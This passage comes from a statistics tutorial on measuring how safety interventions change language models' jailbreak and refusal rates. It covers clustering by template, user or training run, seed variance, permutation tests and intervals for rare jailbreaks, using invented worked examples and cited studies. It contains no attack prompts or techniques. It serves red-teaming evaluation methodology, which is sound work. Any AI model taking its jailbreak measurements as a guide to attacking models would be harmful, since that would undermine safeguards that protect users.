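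In the variant, $\nu$ drops to 3.4, although there are still 12 templates. The multiplier is then 3.0, and the interval around 26.4 points runs from −4 to 57. With CR0 and 1.96, it would run from 12 to 41 and wrongly suggest a clear effect. Steigerwald (2018) also notes in *Cluster Robust* that the degrees of freedom are at most the number of clusters less one, and that unequal cluster sizes lower them further. This is one reason why data with many clusters can still have the "few clusters" problem, which Cameron and Miller (2022) warn about in *Cluster-Robust Inference*.

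The engineer could also average the falls within each template, then take the unweighted mean of the 12 averages. This again gives a fall of 15 points, with a standard error based on 11 degrees of freedom, but it estimates the average over templates instead of the average over prompts. The average over templates is often the better target, because the number of prompts per template in a benchmark usually reflects how easy they were to produce, not how often attackers use the template.

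Many benchmarks insert the same 50 requests into every template, so outputs share a request as well as a template. If the templates and requests are both samples, the standard solution is two-way clustering, which adds the variance clustered by template to the variance clustered by request, then subtracts the variance clustered by the combination of the two because it would otherwise be counted twice. If the requests are a fixed list, clustering by template is enough.

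### The wild cluster bootstrap

Bell and McCaffrey's method still assumes that a t-distribution describes the ratio of the estimate to its standard error. The wild cluster bootstrap instead builds the distribution of this ratio from the data. To test whether the average effect is zero, the engineer would proceed as follows:

1. Calculate the ratio of the estimate to its clustered standard error. In the example this is 15/4.9, or about 3.0.
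2. Assume that the true average effect is zero, so that each template's fall is pure deviation.
3. Toss a coin for each template and, on tails, reverse the sign of all its differences. Prompts in the same template keep their correlation because they change sign together.
4. Recalculate the estimate, the standard error and their ratio.
5. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the ratio is at least as far from zero as the original one.

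With 12 templates there are only $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ combinations of signs, so the engineer can try them all. In 72 of them the ratio is at least as extreme as in the real data, which gives a p-value of 0.018. The t-distribution with 11 degrees of freedom gives 0.011, and CR0 with a normal distribution gives 0.0015. All three are below 5%, but the last greatly overstates the evidence. To get a confidence interval, the engineer repeats the test for other assumed effects and keeps those the test does not reject.

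*Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* reports that leaving out step 2, so that the bootstrap does not assume a zero effect, generally works slightly less well. The paper also notes that earlier versions all build on CR1, and it proposes several new ones.

The method cannot produce a small p-value when there are very few groups. With five templates there are 32 combinations of signs, and two of them, the original data and the data with every sign flipped, always give a result at least as extreme as the observed one. The p-value therefore cannot be smaller than 2/32, or 6.25%, even if the intervention works perfectly on all five templates. With six templates the minimum is 3.1%.

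### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

Before running a study, an engineer needs a way to predict how much clustering will cost. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ is the share of total variance that lies between groups. With $m$ prompts per group, clustering multiplies the variance of a mean by the design effect

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

In the example, the observed falls have a variance of 291 squared points between templates. About 50 of this is noise from having 50 prompts per template, which leaves 241. The variance within templates is 2,500, so $\rho$ is $241/2741$, or 0.088. Even a value this small gives a design effect of $1 + 49 \times 0.088 = 5.3$. For a claim about new templates, the 600 prompts give only as much precision as about 113 unrelated ones.

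The same variances show how the engineer could have used the budget better:

| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Standard error for new templates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50 | 600 | 4.9 |
| 12 | 100 | 1,200 | 4.7 |
| 24 | 25 | 600 | 3.8 |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 2.9 |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 2.1 |

Doubling the number of requests in each template barely reduces the standard error, but spreading the original 600 prompts over 60 templates reduces it by over 40%.

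Published measurements of the design effect come mostly from tests of ability. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for the scores of Anthropic models on three tests. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large on DROP, which has many questions about each text passage, and 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, which has only a few. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, which implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.28.

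Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how well the design effect predicts real variation. The data are from mathematics and coding benchmarks, and the outcome is a single model's score, not a difference between two arms. In GSM-Symbolic, each template is a school mathematics problem with changeable names and numbers. Qiu had a small Qwen model solve the problems, and then repeatedly drew 100 of them from varying numbers of templates:

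| Templates × problems | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage, problems treated as independent | Coverage, resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, although the actual variation more than tripled. Resampling whole templates, the bootstrap counterpart of a clustered standard error, helped a great deal but did not fully correct the problem with ten templates. Qiu drew the templates separately from three levels of difficulty, so the ten-template row had only three or four per level to resample.

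The best intervals used information from outside the sample. Qiu estimated $\rho$ as 0.74 from other problems and multiplied the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. This multiplier is 2.8 for ten templates with ten problems each. Coverage on the designs with repeated templates rose to between 93% and 98%. For pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, coverage with the same correction was only 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten.

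The coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks from 12 software repositories. Tasks from the same repository have much less in common than variants of one mathematics problem, with a median intraclass correlation of 0.034 across 129 submitted systems. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories still raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Resampling whole repositories gave coverage of 91% with eight repositories, 53% with two and 0% with one. No formula can fix the one-repository case, because a single repository contains no information about differences between repositories.

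Qiu also found that the textbook design effect can mislead when the pool of groups is small. Drawing five tasks from each of eight repositories gave a slightly smaller standard deviation than drawing 40 tasks at random, because only ten repositories had enough tasks and each draw included eight of them. Predictions that ignored this were off by 13% to 35% across the two benchmarks. For the same reason, the variance between groups counts less in Abadie and colleagues' formula as a study covers more of the groups.

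If every prompt runs in both arms, the relevant intraclass correlation is that of the paired differences. Kotawala measured it for adjacently ranked models on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Across nine pairs of models, the median was 0.0010 and the maximum 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject, these values gave design effects of 1.9 and 31.5. For the pair with the highest correlation, the number of questions needed to detect the gap reliably rose from 432 to 13,621, more than the test contains. Correcting for clustering raised the number of gaps too small to detect reliably from four of the nine to six.

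Whether this correction is appropriate depends on what the claim is about. The 14 subjects are the whole of MMLU-Pro, so there is no reason to cluster for a claim about new questions in those subjects. If the claim is about knowledge in general, the subjects are a sample, though hardly a random one. Kotawala also grouped the questions into four quarters by difficulty, which made all nine gaps too small to detect. Results within each quarter are strongly correlated, but the four quarters are not a sample from a larger set, so clustering is clearly inappropriate by Abadie and colleagues' criteria.

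Neither study covers jailbreak templates. The difference between two general-purpose models is probably fairly even across subjects, whereas a system prompt that warns against role-play affects some templates strongly and others not at all. The intraclass correlation of 0.088 in the invented example is therefore plausible, but a pilot study should measure the actual value. Qiu recommends at least 15 groups with several problems each for such a pilot. With six groups, the predicted standard deviations were sometimes off by more than a third.

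### When whole users or templates go to one arm

On a live system, a company usually randomises users rather than individual messages, so that nobody sees the assistant's behaviour change in the middle of a conversation. All of a user's messages are then in the same arm, and a few users who constantly try to break the model can raise the jailbreak rate of whichever arm they land in. The standard error therefore has to be clustered by user, even if the company only cares about its present users.

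If every user sends the same number of messages, the company can calculate one rate per user and apply Neyman's estimator to these rates. CR2 gives the same result from a regression on all messages. If some users send more messages than others, the regression gives them more weight, and the company has to decide whether it wants the effect per message or per user.

Suppose a company assigns 500 users to each arm, each user sends 40 messages, the refusal rate is about 10%, and the intraclass correlation is 0.2:

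| Users per arm | Messages per user | Total messages | Standard error of the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40 | 40,000 | 0.89 |
| 500 | 80 | 80,000 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 80,000 | 0.63 |

An analyst who treated the 40,000 messages as independent would report 0.30. Doubling the length of the test with the same users barely reduces the standard error, but doubling the number of users divides it by $\sqrt 2$. The error from ignoring such an assignment can be large. When Abadie and colleagues gave all residents of a state in the census data the same treatment status, the standard error was 0.0312 with clustering and 0.0012 without.

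Assigning whole templates to arms is even worse because there are few of them. If the engineer had put six of the 12 templates in each arm, the templates' differences in difficulty would no longer cancel. With a standard deviation of 21 points between the jailbreak rates of templates in the same arm, the standard error would be $21 \times \sqrt{1/6 + 1/6}$, or 12 points, compared with 4.9 when every template ran in both arms. With ten degrees of freedom, a fall of 15 points would have a 95% interval from −12 to 42.

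The clustered formula fails if only one template or user is treated. The treated rate is then that group's own rate, so its residuals add up to zero. As a result, CR0 and CR1 include no variance from the treated arm, and CR2 is undefined. With two treated groups of equal size, CR0 includes half the variance it should from that arm. CR2 corrects this on average, but with so few degrees of freedom that the interval is very wide. A company that tries a new filter on a single large customer can measure what happened to that customer, but it cannot put a standard error on the effect for others without assuming that treated customers vary as much as untreated ones.

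## When the intervention is a training method

The same model can be tested with and without a system prompt, but a training method produces a different model with each random seed (the number that sets, for example, the order of the training examples). The unit of assignment is therefore the training run. A team that trains one model with a new safety method and one without it has only one unit in each arm. However many prompts the team uses, the result supports conclusions only about those two models, not about the method in general.

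Suppose a team trains five models with its standard method and five with a new safety method, and each model answers the same 1,000 harmful prompts once. The jailbreak rates, in percent, are:

| Arm | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 12 | 18 | 25 | 9 | 21 | 17 | 6.5 |
| Treated | 8 | 14 | 6 | 11 | 16 | 11 | 4.1 |

The new method seems to lower the rate by 6 points. If the team had trained only one model per arm, it would have had one of 25 possible pairs, with an estimated effect anywhere from −19 points (6% against 25%) to +7 points (16% against 9%). The new method does worse in five of the 25 pairs. In three of those five, a standard test on 1,000 outputs per arm finds a significant difference. The two models in each of those three pairs do differ, but the results from all ten models suggest it would be wrong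 to conclude that the new method is worse.

### One rate per run

The simplest correct analysis reduces each run to its jailbreak rate and applies Neyman's estimator to the runs. The sample variances of the rates are 42.5 squared points in the control arm and 17 in the treated arm, so

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{17}{5} + \frac{42.5}{5}} = \sqrt{11.9} = 3.45 \text{ points}.$$

Each variance comes from only five numbers, so the interval needs a t-distribution. Welch's formula gives the degrees of freedom for two arms with unequal variances:

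$$\nu = \frac{(s_1^2/R_1 + s_0^2/R_0)^2}{\dfrac{(s_1^2/R_1)^2}{R_1-1} + \dfrac{(s_0^2/R_0)^2}{R_0-1}} = \frac{11.9^2}{(3.4^2 + 8.5^2)/4} = 6.8,$$

where $R_1$ and $R_0$ are the numbers of treated and control runs. With 6.8 degrees of freedom, the interval extends 2.38 standard errors to either side, from −14.2 to +2.2 points. The data fit a large benefit, but they also fit a small harm.

Treating the 5,000 outputs in each arm as independent gives a standard error of 0.69 points and an interval from −7.4 to −4.6. If the run-level standard error is right, intervals this narrow cover the true effect only about 30% of the time, so this one makes the method's benefit look far more certain than it is.

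### What more prompts cannot reduce

Some models are more lenient than others across the board. Each model also has its own weak spots, so a prompt that breaks one run may fail on the next. With $R$ runs per arm, $n$ prompts that all runs share, and $K$ outputs per prompt from each run, the variance of the estimated effect is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\tau) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tau_i)}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}\times\text{prompt}}}{Rn} + \frac{\overline{\sigma^2}}{RnK}.$$

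Here $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ is the variance between runs in jailbreak rate over the whole population of prompts, and $\sigma^2_{\text{run}\times\text{prompt}}$ is the variance due to weaknesses specific to one run. These two terms and the output noise $\overline{\sigma^2}$ are each summed over the two arms. The effect $\tau_i$ on prompt $i$ is now an average over all the runs that the two methods could produce. Its variance appears only once because $\tau_i$ is already a difference between the arms. As before, the term $\mathrm{Var}(\tau_i)/n$ drops out for a fixed list of prompts.

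The number of prompts does not appear under the run variance, so with unlimited prompts the standard error is still $\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}/R}$. Suppose the run variance is 58 squared points, the variance of the effects 400, the run-by-prompt variance 300 and the output noise 1,300. These values are consistent with the ten rates above. They give:

| Runs per arm | Prompts | Outputs per prompt and run | Total outputs | Standard error (points) |
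|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 1 | 200,000 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 500 | 1 | 10,000 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 250 | 1 | 10,000 | 2.2 |

With one run per arm, using a hundred times as many prompts lowers the standard error by about 0.1 points, and the team could not estimate that standard error from its own data. To detect a 6-point effect with 80% power, the team would need about 15 runs per arm with 1,000 prompts.

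The spread of the observed run rates already includes the run variance, the run-by-prompt variance and the output noise. It does not include $\mathrm{Var}(\tau_i)/n$, because all ten models answered the same prompts. The 3.45 points from the previous calculation are therefore correct for these 1,000 prompts, and allowing for new prompts raises the figure only to 3.5 points.

### How far apart identical training runs end up

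In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured this for fine-tuning on harmless data, which tends to weaken a model's refusals. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, with five seeds for each combination, and saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) after each of five passes through the data. A further set of Llama runs on the model's own answers brought the total to 150 checkpoints. They gave each checkpoint 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench and used a judge model to decide which requests the checkpoint had fulfilled.

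In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through Dolly fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Five runs with a range of 9 points typically have a standard deviation of about 3.9 points, so a comparison of two such methods with one run each would have a standard error of about 5.5 points. That figure reflects the worst case and includes output noise, since responses were sampled at a temperature of 0.7. But output noise alone on 440 prompts would typically produce a range of at most 4.6 points among five runs, so the training seed probably also contributed.

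Fraser and colleagues' main finding does not depend on the seed, because fine-tuning on the two datasets made both models substantially more harmful. Smaller effects are less certain. A higher sampling temperature made the Llama models more harmful on average, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one model could have concluded the opposite. The 150 checkpoints also come from only 30 training runs, so an analysis that treated them as 150 independent models would repeat the mistake of counting outputs.

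Seeds also matter in other work on fine-tuning. Bui, Savova and Wang (2025) found in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* that both overall scores and individual predictions on tests of language understanding varied significantly across seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which is not about safety, the variance between training runs was about twice the sampling variance that papers usually report.

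Pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text, also adds variation. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took small models pretrained on 25 datasets, with three runs per dataset, and gave each model the same safety training twice, using different seeds. They collected 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from each of the 150 resulting models. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in how often a model failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32%, and the safety-training seed for 19%. About half of the variance therefore came from chance in training, though these shares are rough (the 95% interval for the dataset's share runs from 12% to 70%).

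Estimating a dataset's average non-refusal rate from a single model gave a standard error of 3.44 points, almost as large as the standard deviation of the averages across the 25 datasets (3.5 points). When Chang and colleagues compared two datasets using one model each, they got their order wrong in 23.4% of cases, judging by the average over all six models per dataset. Averaging over three pretraining runs per dataset reduced the standard error to 1.99 points.

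In the same data, weak spots varied between pretraining runs. After a correction for output noise, the correlation across prompts between two models' non-refusal rates was 0.984 when the models shared a pretraining run and 0.811 when they came from different runs on the same dataset. This run-by-prompt variation nearly averages out over thousands of prompts but matters for small subsets, such as the 5 to 24 prompts for each of 91 attack templates. The most successful template on one model was also the most successful on a second model in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run and 27% of pairs that did not. Claims about which attack works best therefore need more runs than claims about an overall rate.

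### Recent safety methods with several seeds

When papers on safety training report several seeds, usually only the large differences between methods are distinguishable from the variation between runs. *DACE* (2026) trains a model alongside an evolving attacker, and reports three runs each for this method and for MAGIC, an earlier one. On attack prompts from WildJailbreak, the average success rates differed by 12.83 points, with standard deviations between runs of 0.70 points for DACE and 1.55 for MAGIC. This gives a standard error of 0.98 points with 2.8 degrees of freedom, and a confidence interval from 9.6 to 16.1 points. The MAGIC runs are not exact replicates, because one is the published model and the other two are local reruns. On harmless requests and instruction following, the paper attributes the order of the two methods to noise.

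The attack success rates in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) had standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.5 points over three seeds. With three runs per arm, if both arms have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them extends 5.7 points to either side, which is too wide to establish a difference of 4 or 5 points.

Side effects may need more runs than the main effect. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained matched versions of a Qwen model with two seeds. The seeds differed by at most 2.3 percentage points in the rate of unsafe responses to harmful requests, but by as much as 8.0 points in the rate of refusals on XSTest's harmless prompts. With two runs per arm there are at most two degrees of freedom, so a 95% confidence interval extends at least 4.3 standard errors to either side.

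Readers also have to check what the seed changed. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) reports a "multi-seed" evaluation of a method that rescales some of a model's weights. The five seeds affect the sampling of outputs and the search for attack strings. The standard deviations are up to 3.6 points with the method and 4.8 without it. They are useful for claims about the six models in the study, but they don't include variation between training runs.

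### Differences that come from a small set of prompts

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) trained the same configuration twice, and the two models' refusal rates after an attack differed by 20 percentage points. The test had only ten prompts, so the difference amounts to two responses and may reflect the size of the test more than any general difference between the models.

Earlier research on image classifiers found this pattern on a much larger scale. Keller Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained classifiers on the CIFAR-10 collection of small images for four different durations, with 60,000 runs for each. With the longest training, accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.15 points between runs. Jordan then split the test images in half. The best quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points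 better than average on the other, so the advantage of a good seed was mainly limited to particular images.

To estimate the variation that would remain on an unlimited supply of images, he subtracts the part that comes from the finite test set:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{run}} = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(V_{\text{test}} - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i V_i\right).$$

$V_{\text{test}}$ is the variance between runs of the score on all $n$ test items, and $V_i$ is the variance between runs of the result on item $i$. The subtraction removes the variance that would exist if runs made their errors independently on every image. It reduced the standard deviation from 0.15 to about 0.03 points. But with only four passes through the training data, the standard deviation fell only from 0.56 to 0.52 points. Real differences between runs also appeared when training was unstable and when the test data came from a different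 distribution than the training data.

Jailbreak tests resemble this last exception, because attackers write prompts that are unlike the model's training data. With 3,212 unrelated prompts, independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.9 points (somewhat more if prompts share templates), far less than the 3.44 points that Chang and colleagues measured. Most of the variation in their study therefore probably reflects real differences between models. The standard error from run rates includes both these differences and the independent errors, so it needs no correction. Separating the two helps in deciding whether to add more prompts or more training runs.

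### Clustering by run and by prompt

In the example, prompts and runs are crossed, since every model answers every prompt. Each output shares its run with 999 others and its prompt with nine others. The two-way clustering that suits requests in shared templates also suits this design. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering*, proposed the estimator, which here is

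$$\hat V = \hat V_{\text{run}} + \hat V_{\text{prompt}} - \hat V_{\text{run and prompt}}.$$

With one output per combination of run and prompt, the subtracted part is the ordinary robust variance, and the formula becomes the one in Thompson (2009), *Simple Formulas for Standard Errors that Cluster by Both Firm and Time*. With the variances assumed above and Neyman's estimator for the run part, the formula gives $11.9 + 0.7 - 0.5 = 12.1$ squared points, or a standard error of 3.5 points. Clustering by prompt alone would give 0.85 points, hardly better than treating all outputs as independent.

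Two-way clustering is necessary only if the claim covers both new runs and new prompts. For a claim about these ten models alone, clustering by prompt is enough. Even when the claim covers both, the prompts may add little to the standard error. In the example they add less than 0.1 points, but with 100 prompts they would raise it from 3.8 to 4.3.

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained the older language model BERT 25 times and tested ways to weaken its association between gender and occupation. Their Multi-Bootstrap resamples training runs and test items at the same time. One comparison, with 25 runs per method and 60 occupations, found a difference of 0.064 in a correlation that measures bias. The p-value was 0.132 when they accounted for chance in both the runs and the occupations, but 0.005 when they treated the occupations as fixed and 0.053 when they treated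 the runs as fixed.

The two-way formula needs many runs and many prompts. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) warns that the usual intervals can be seriously unreliable if either number is small. A thousand prompts do not make up for having only three runs. In its simplest form, the formula understates the run part of the variance by a fifth with five runs per arm and by a third with three. The common CR1 correction only partly fixes this. With three runs per arm, a CR1 interval with the normal multiplier of 1.96 covers the true effect only about 85% of the time, if run differences dominate and are normal with equal variances.

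The subtraction can also make the two-way variance smaller than one of the one-way variances, or even negative. This should not happen in large samples, so it is a warning sign. With few runs, it is safer to add the run-level variance and the variance clustered by prompt, and subtract nothing. This gives 3.55 points in the example, which is slightly cautious. The t-distribution should have the degrees of freedom of the run-level analysis.

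### Runs that share a starting point

If a team applies both methods to each of several base models, it can analyse one difference per base model, which removes differences in how lenient the base models were initially. In another experiment, Sellam and colleagues further trained each of their 25 models to reduce gender bias. The bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 before this training and from 0.0 to 0.4 after it. Although the ranges overlap, the average fall in the paired analysis was 0.162 (p = 0.001).

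In the study by Chang and colleagues, the pretraining run accounted for roughly five eighths of the variance among models from the same dataset. If the share were similar in safety training, and a method had the same effect on every base model, pairing by base model would lower the standard error by about 40%. When each base model has several runs per method, the team should average each method's runs before taking the difference between methods, because base models are the independent units for a claim about other base models. If all runs start from one base model, pairing by base model is impossible, and the claim is limited to that model.

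Using the same seed number in both arms is a much weaker form of pairing than sharing a pretraining run. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, then gave the new models the same safety training. Small differences in how graphics processors calculate can make runs with the same seed diverge. The non-refusal rates of models from the three runs had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models that shared a pretraining run. Sharing only the initial weights or only the order of the data had no detectable benefit. Short fine-tuning runs with the same seed may stay more similar, but a team would have to measure this.

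Pairing can also widen the confidence interval. Suppose the runs in each column of the first table share a seed. The differences are then −4, −4, −19, +2 and −5 points, with a standard error of 3.48 points, about the same as before. But five differences have only four degrees of freedom, so the interval widens to between −15.7 and +3.7 points. The team should therefore decide whether to pair the runs before it sees the results, based on what the runs actually share.

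### Permutation tests

A permutation test does not assume that the jailbreak rates are normally distributed. The team pools the ten rates, goes through all 252 ways of labelling five of them as treated, and calculates the difference between the arms each time. The p-value is the share of labellings in which the difference is at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. A difference of 6 points or more occurs in 34 of the 252 labellings, so the p-value is 0.135. Welch's t-test gives 0.13.

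The number of runs limits how small the p-value can be. The most extreme labelling always has a mirror image with all labels exchanged, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is two divided by the number of labellings:

| Runs per arm | Labellings | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 10% |
| 4 | 70 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 252 | 0.8% |

With three runs per arm, no result can reach the 5% level without an assumption about how run rates are distributed, and this includes the 12.83-point difference between DACE and MAGIC. The t-interval for that difference excludes zero by a wide margin, but it assumes that run rates are roughly normal, and three runs per arm are too few to check that assumption.

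For paired runs, the test reverses the signs of the differences instead, as the wild cluster bootstrap does for templates. The same limit applies, so a paired study needs at least six pairs to reach the 5% level. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), on reinforcement learning with random rewards, applies this test with up to 32 seeds. It treats the seeds, rather than its 200 evaluation questions, as the units of replication.

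The labels must also be exchangeable if the methods do not differ. If the team trained all control models in spring and all treated models in autumn with newer software, the test cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the software. Randomly assigning the methods to training slots prevents this.

### No effect on any run or no effect on average

When the test relabels a run, it leaves that run's jailbreak rate unchanged. This is correct only if each run would have ended with the same rate in either arm, which is called the sharp null hypothesis, or Fisher's null. If the runs are a sample from all possible runs, the corresponding hypothesis is that both methods produce the same distribution of jailbreak rates. A team usually wants to test the weak null hypothesis, or Neyman's null, which is that the average effect is zero.

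With heterogeneous effects, the average effect can be zero even though the sharp null is false. Suppose a new method makes some runs much safer and others much less safe. Its average jailbreak rate equals that of the standard method, but the standard deviation between runs is 8 points instead of 2. Shuffling the labels mixes the two kinds of runs, so the permutation test in effect divides the variance of each arm by the size of the other arm, like the pooled standard error. In large samples this gives:

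| Treated runs | Control runs | True standard deviation of the difference | Standard deviation under relabelling | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 28% |
| 50 | 50 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 5% |
| 80 | 20 | 1.0 | 1.8 | under 0.1% |

Few teams train a hundred models, but a similar problem arises with 5 treated and 20 control runs, which have the same ratios. Ding (2014), in *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference*, explains when the permutation test rejects too often and when too rarely. In one of his simulations, the more variable arm had 70 units and the other had 30. The permutation test rejected in 8 of 1,000 repetitions, while a test with Neyman's variance rejected in 70. Ding also shows that the permutation test cannot produce excess false positives in large samples with yes-or-no outcomes, because equal averages then imply equal variances.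 This result applies to a comparison of single outputs from prompts assigned at random, but not to a comparison of jailbreak rates between runs.

The remedy is to divide the difference by Neyman's standard error, which gives a studentised statistic, and to recalculate both the difference and its standard error for every relabelling. Relabelling may still make the differences too small or too large, but their standard errors change to match, so the ratio keeps roughly the right distribution. *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* (Wu and Ding, 2018) shows that such a test is exact under the sharp null and, in large samples, does not reject a true weak null too often. For matched pairs, according to *Randomization Inference* (2024), the unstudentised test is generally conservative in large samples, while a suitable studentised version is exact.

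Studentising does not change the p-value when both arms have the same number of runs. The total spread of the ten rates is the same for every labelling, so a larger difference between the arms means a smaller spread within them. Both versions therefore rank the labellings in the same order, and the p-value in the example is again 34/252. Equal arms are the simplest protection for a small study, because the guarantees for the studentised test under the weak null require many runs. With few pairs, the sign-reversal test also needs the differences to be symmetric around zero under the null, not just to average zero.

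## Rare jailbreaks, best-of-k scores and mislabelled outputs

Robust, paired and clustered standard errors all measure how much the observed outcomes vary. Suppose a company adds an input filter, runs 100 unrelated harmful prompts ten times each, and finds no jailbreak in the 1,000 outputs. Every residual is zero, so all versions from HC0 to CR3 give a standard error of zero, and the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though the company hasn't shown that jailbreaks are impossible.

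### What zero jailbreaks can rule out

A better upper limit is the highest jailbreak rate that would still produce no jailbreaks at least 5% of the time. With $n$ independent outputs and a jailbreak rate of $p$, the chance of seeing no jailbreaks is $(1-p)^n$. This chance is 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, an approximation known as the rule of three. For 1,000 independent outputs, the upper 95% limit is therefore about 0.3%. If the 1,000 outputs come from 100 prompts with ten outputs each, and the outputs for a prompt always agree, then ten outputs contain no more information than one. In that case $n$ is 100 and the limit is about 3%.

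For the average rate on these 100 prompts, the 0.3% limit is valid as long as repeated outputs are independent, even if some prompts are much more dangerous than others. This is because the rule of three already assumes that all prompts are equally dangerous, which is the case where zero jailbreaks are most likely for a given average rate. For new prompts, only the 3% limit is guaranteed. If 2% of all prompts of this kind always succeeded, a sample of 100 prompts would include none of them 13% of the time, however many outputs the company sampled.

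Between these extremes, analysts can use an effective sample size, the number of outputs divided by the design effect. If the intraclass correlation of outputs for the same prompt is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, the 1,000 outputs count as 270, and the limit is 1.1%. But a study without jailbreaks contains no information about this correlation, so the company would have to take it from the control arm or an earlier study, where jailbreaks were more common and the correlation may have been different. Using the number of prompts is safer. If the prompts came from only 12 templates and the claim covers new templates, the guaranteed limit would be 22%.

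### Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals

Analysts also need intervals that work when there are a few jailbreaks. The normal interval calculates the standard error from the observed rate $\hat p$, which is why it collapses at zero. The Wilson interval instead includes every true rate $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of $\hat p$, with the standard error calculated from $p$ itself. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

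$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/n}\left(\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right),$$

with $z = 1.96$. The interval never extends below 0% or above 100%, and with no jailbreaks its upper limit is $z^2/(n+z^2)$.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the rate at which a count at or below the observed one has a probability of 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which a count at or above the observed one has a probability of 2.5%. The interval covers the true rate at least 95% of the time for any $n$ and $p$, and usually more often. A Bayesian alternative starts with a uniform prior on rates between 0% and 100%. After $c$ jailbreaks in $n$ outputs, the rate has a Beta$(1+c,\,1+n-c)$ distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

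The difference matters for 100 independent outputs and a true jailbreak rate of 1%:

| Method | Interval if no jailbreak occurs | Coverage at a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% to 0% | 63% |
| Wilson | 0% to 3.7% | 92% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely | 0.03% to 3.6% | 92% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 3.6% | 98% |

The normal interval does badly because 37% of such samples contain no jailbreaks. The upper limits exceed 3% because these intervals allow 2.5% error on each side, while the rule of three puts all 5% on one side. The Clopper–Pearson interval's guarantee is probably worth its extra width when a paper claims that a jailbreak rate is below some limit.

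With correlated outputs, $n$ is again the effective sample size. If there are some jailbreaks, it can be estimated by dividing $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ by the squared clustered standard error. Suppose the company finds 12 jailbreaks in the 1,000 outputs, seven from one prompt and five from another. The rate is 1.2%, the standard error clustered by prompt is 0.86 points, and the effective sample size is 162. The Wilson interval runs from 0.3% to 4.3%, compared with 0.7% to 2.1% for 1,000 independent outputs. The normal interval with the clustered standard error would run from −0.5% to 2.9%. The effective sample size is very uncertain because it depends on two prompts, so it would be sensible to report the more cautious interval for $n = 100$ as well.

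### Intervals for the difference between two arms

Suppose 100 control prompts produce four jailbreaks and 100 other prompts, run with a filter, produce none. Neyman's standard error for the effect is 2.0 points, and the normal interval runs from −7.9 to −0.1 points. The filter seems to work, but only because the formula gives the treated arm's 0% rate a standard error of zero.

Newcombe's interval combines the Wilson limits of the two arms. If $l_1$ and $u_1$ are the limits for the treated rate and $l_0$ and $u_0$ those for the control rate, the limits for the effect $\hat\tau = \hat p_1 - \hat p_0$ are

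$$\hat\tau - \sqrt{(\hat p_1 - l_1)^2 + (u_0 - \hat p_0)^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \hat\tau + \sqrt{(u_1 - \hat p_1)^2 + (\hat p_0 - l_0)^2}.$$

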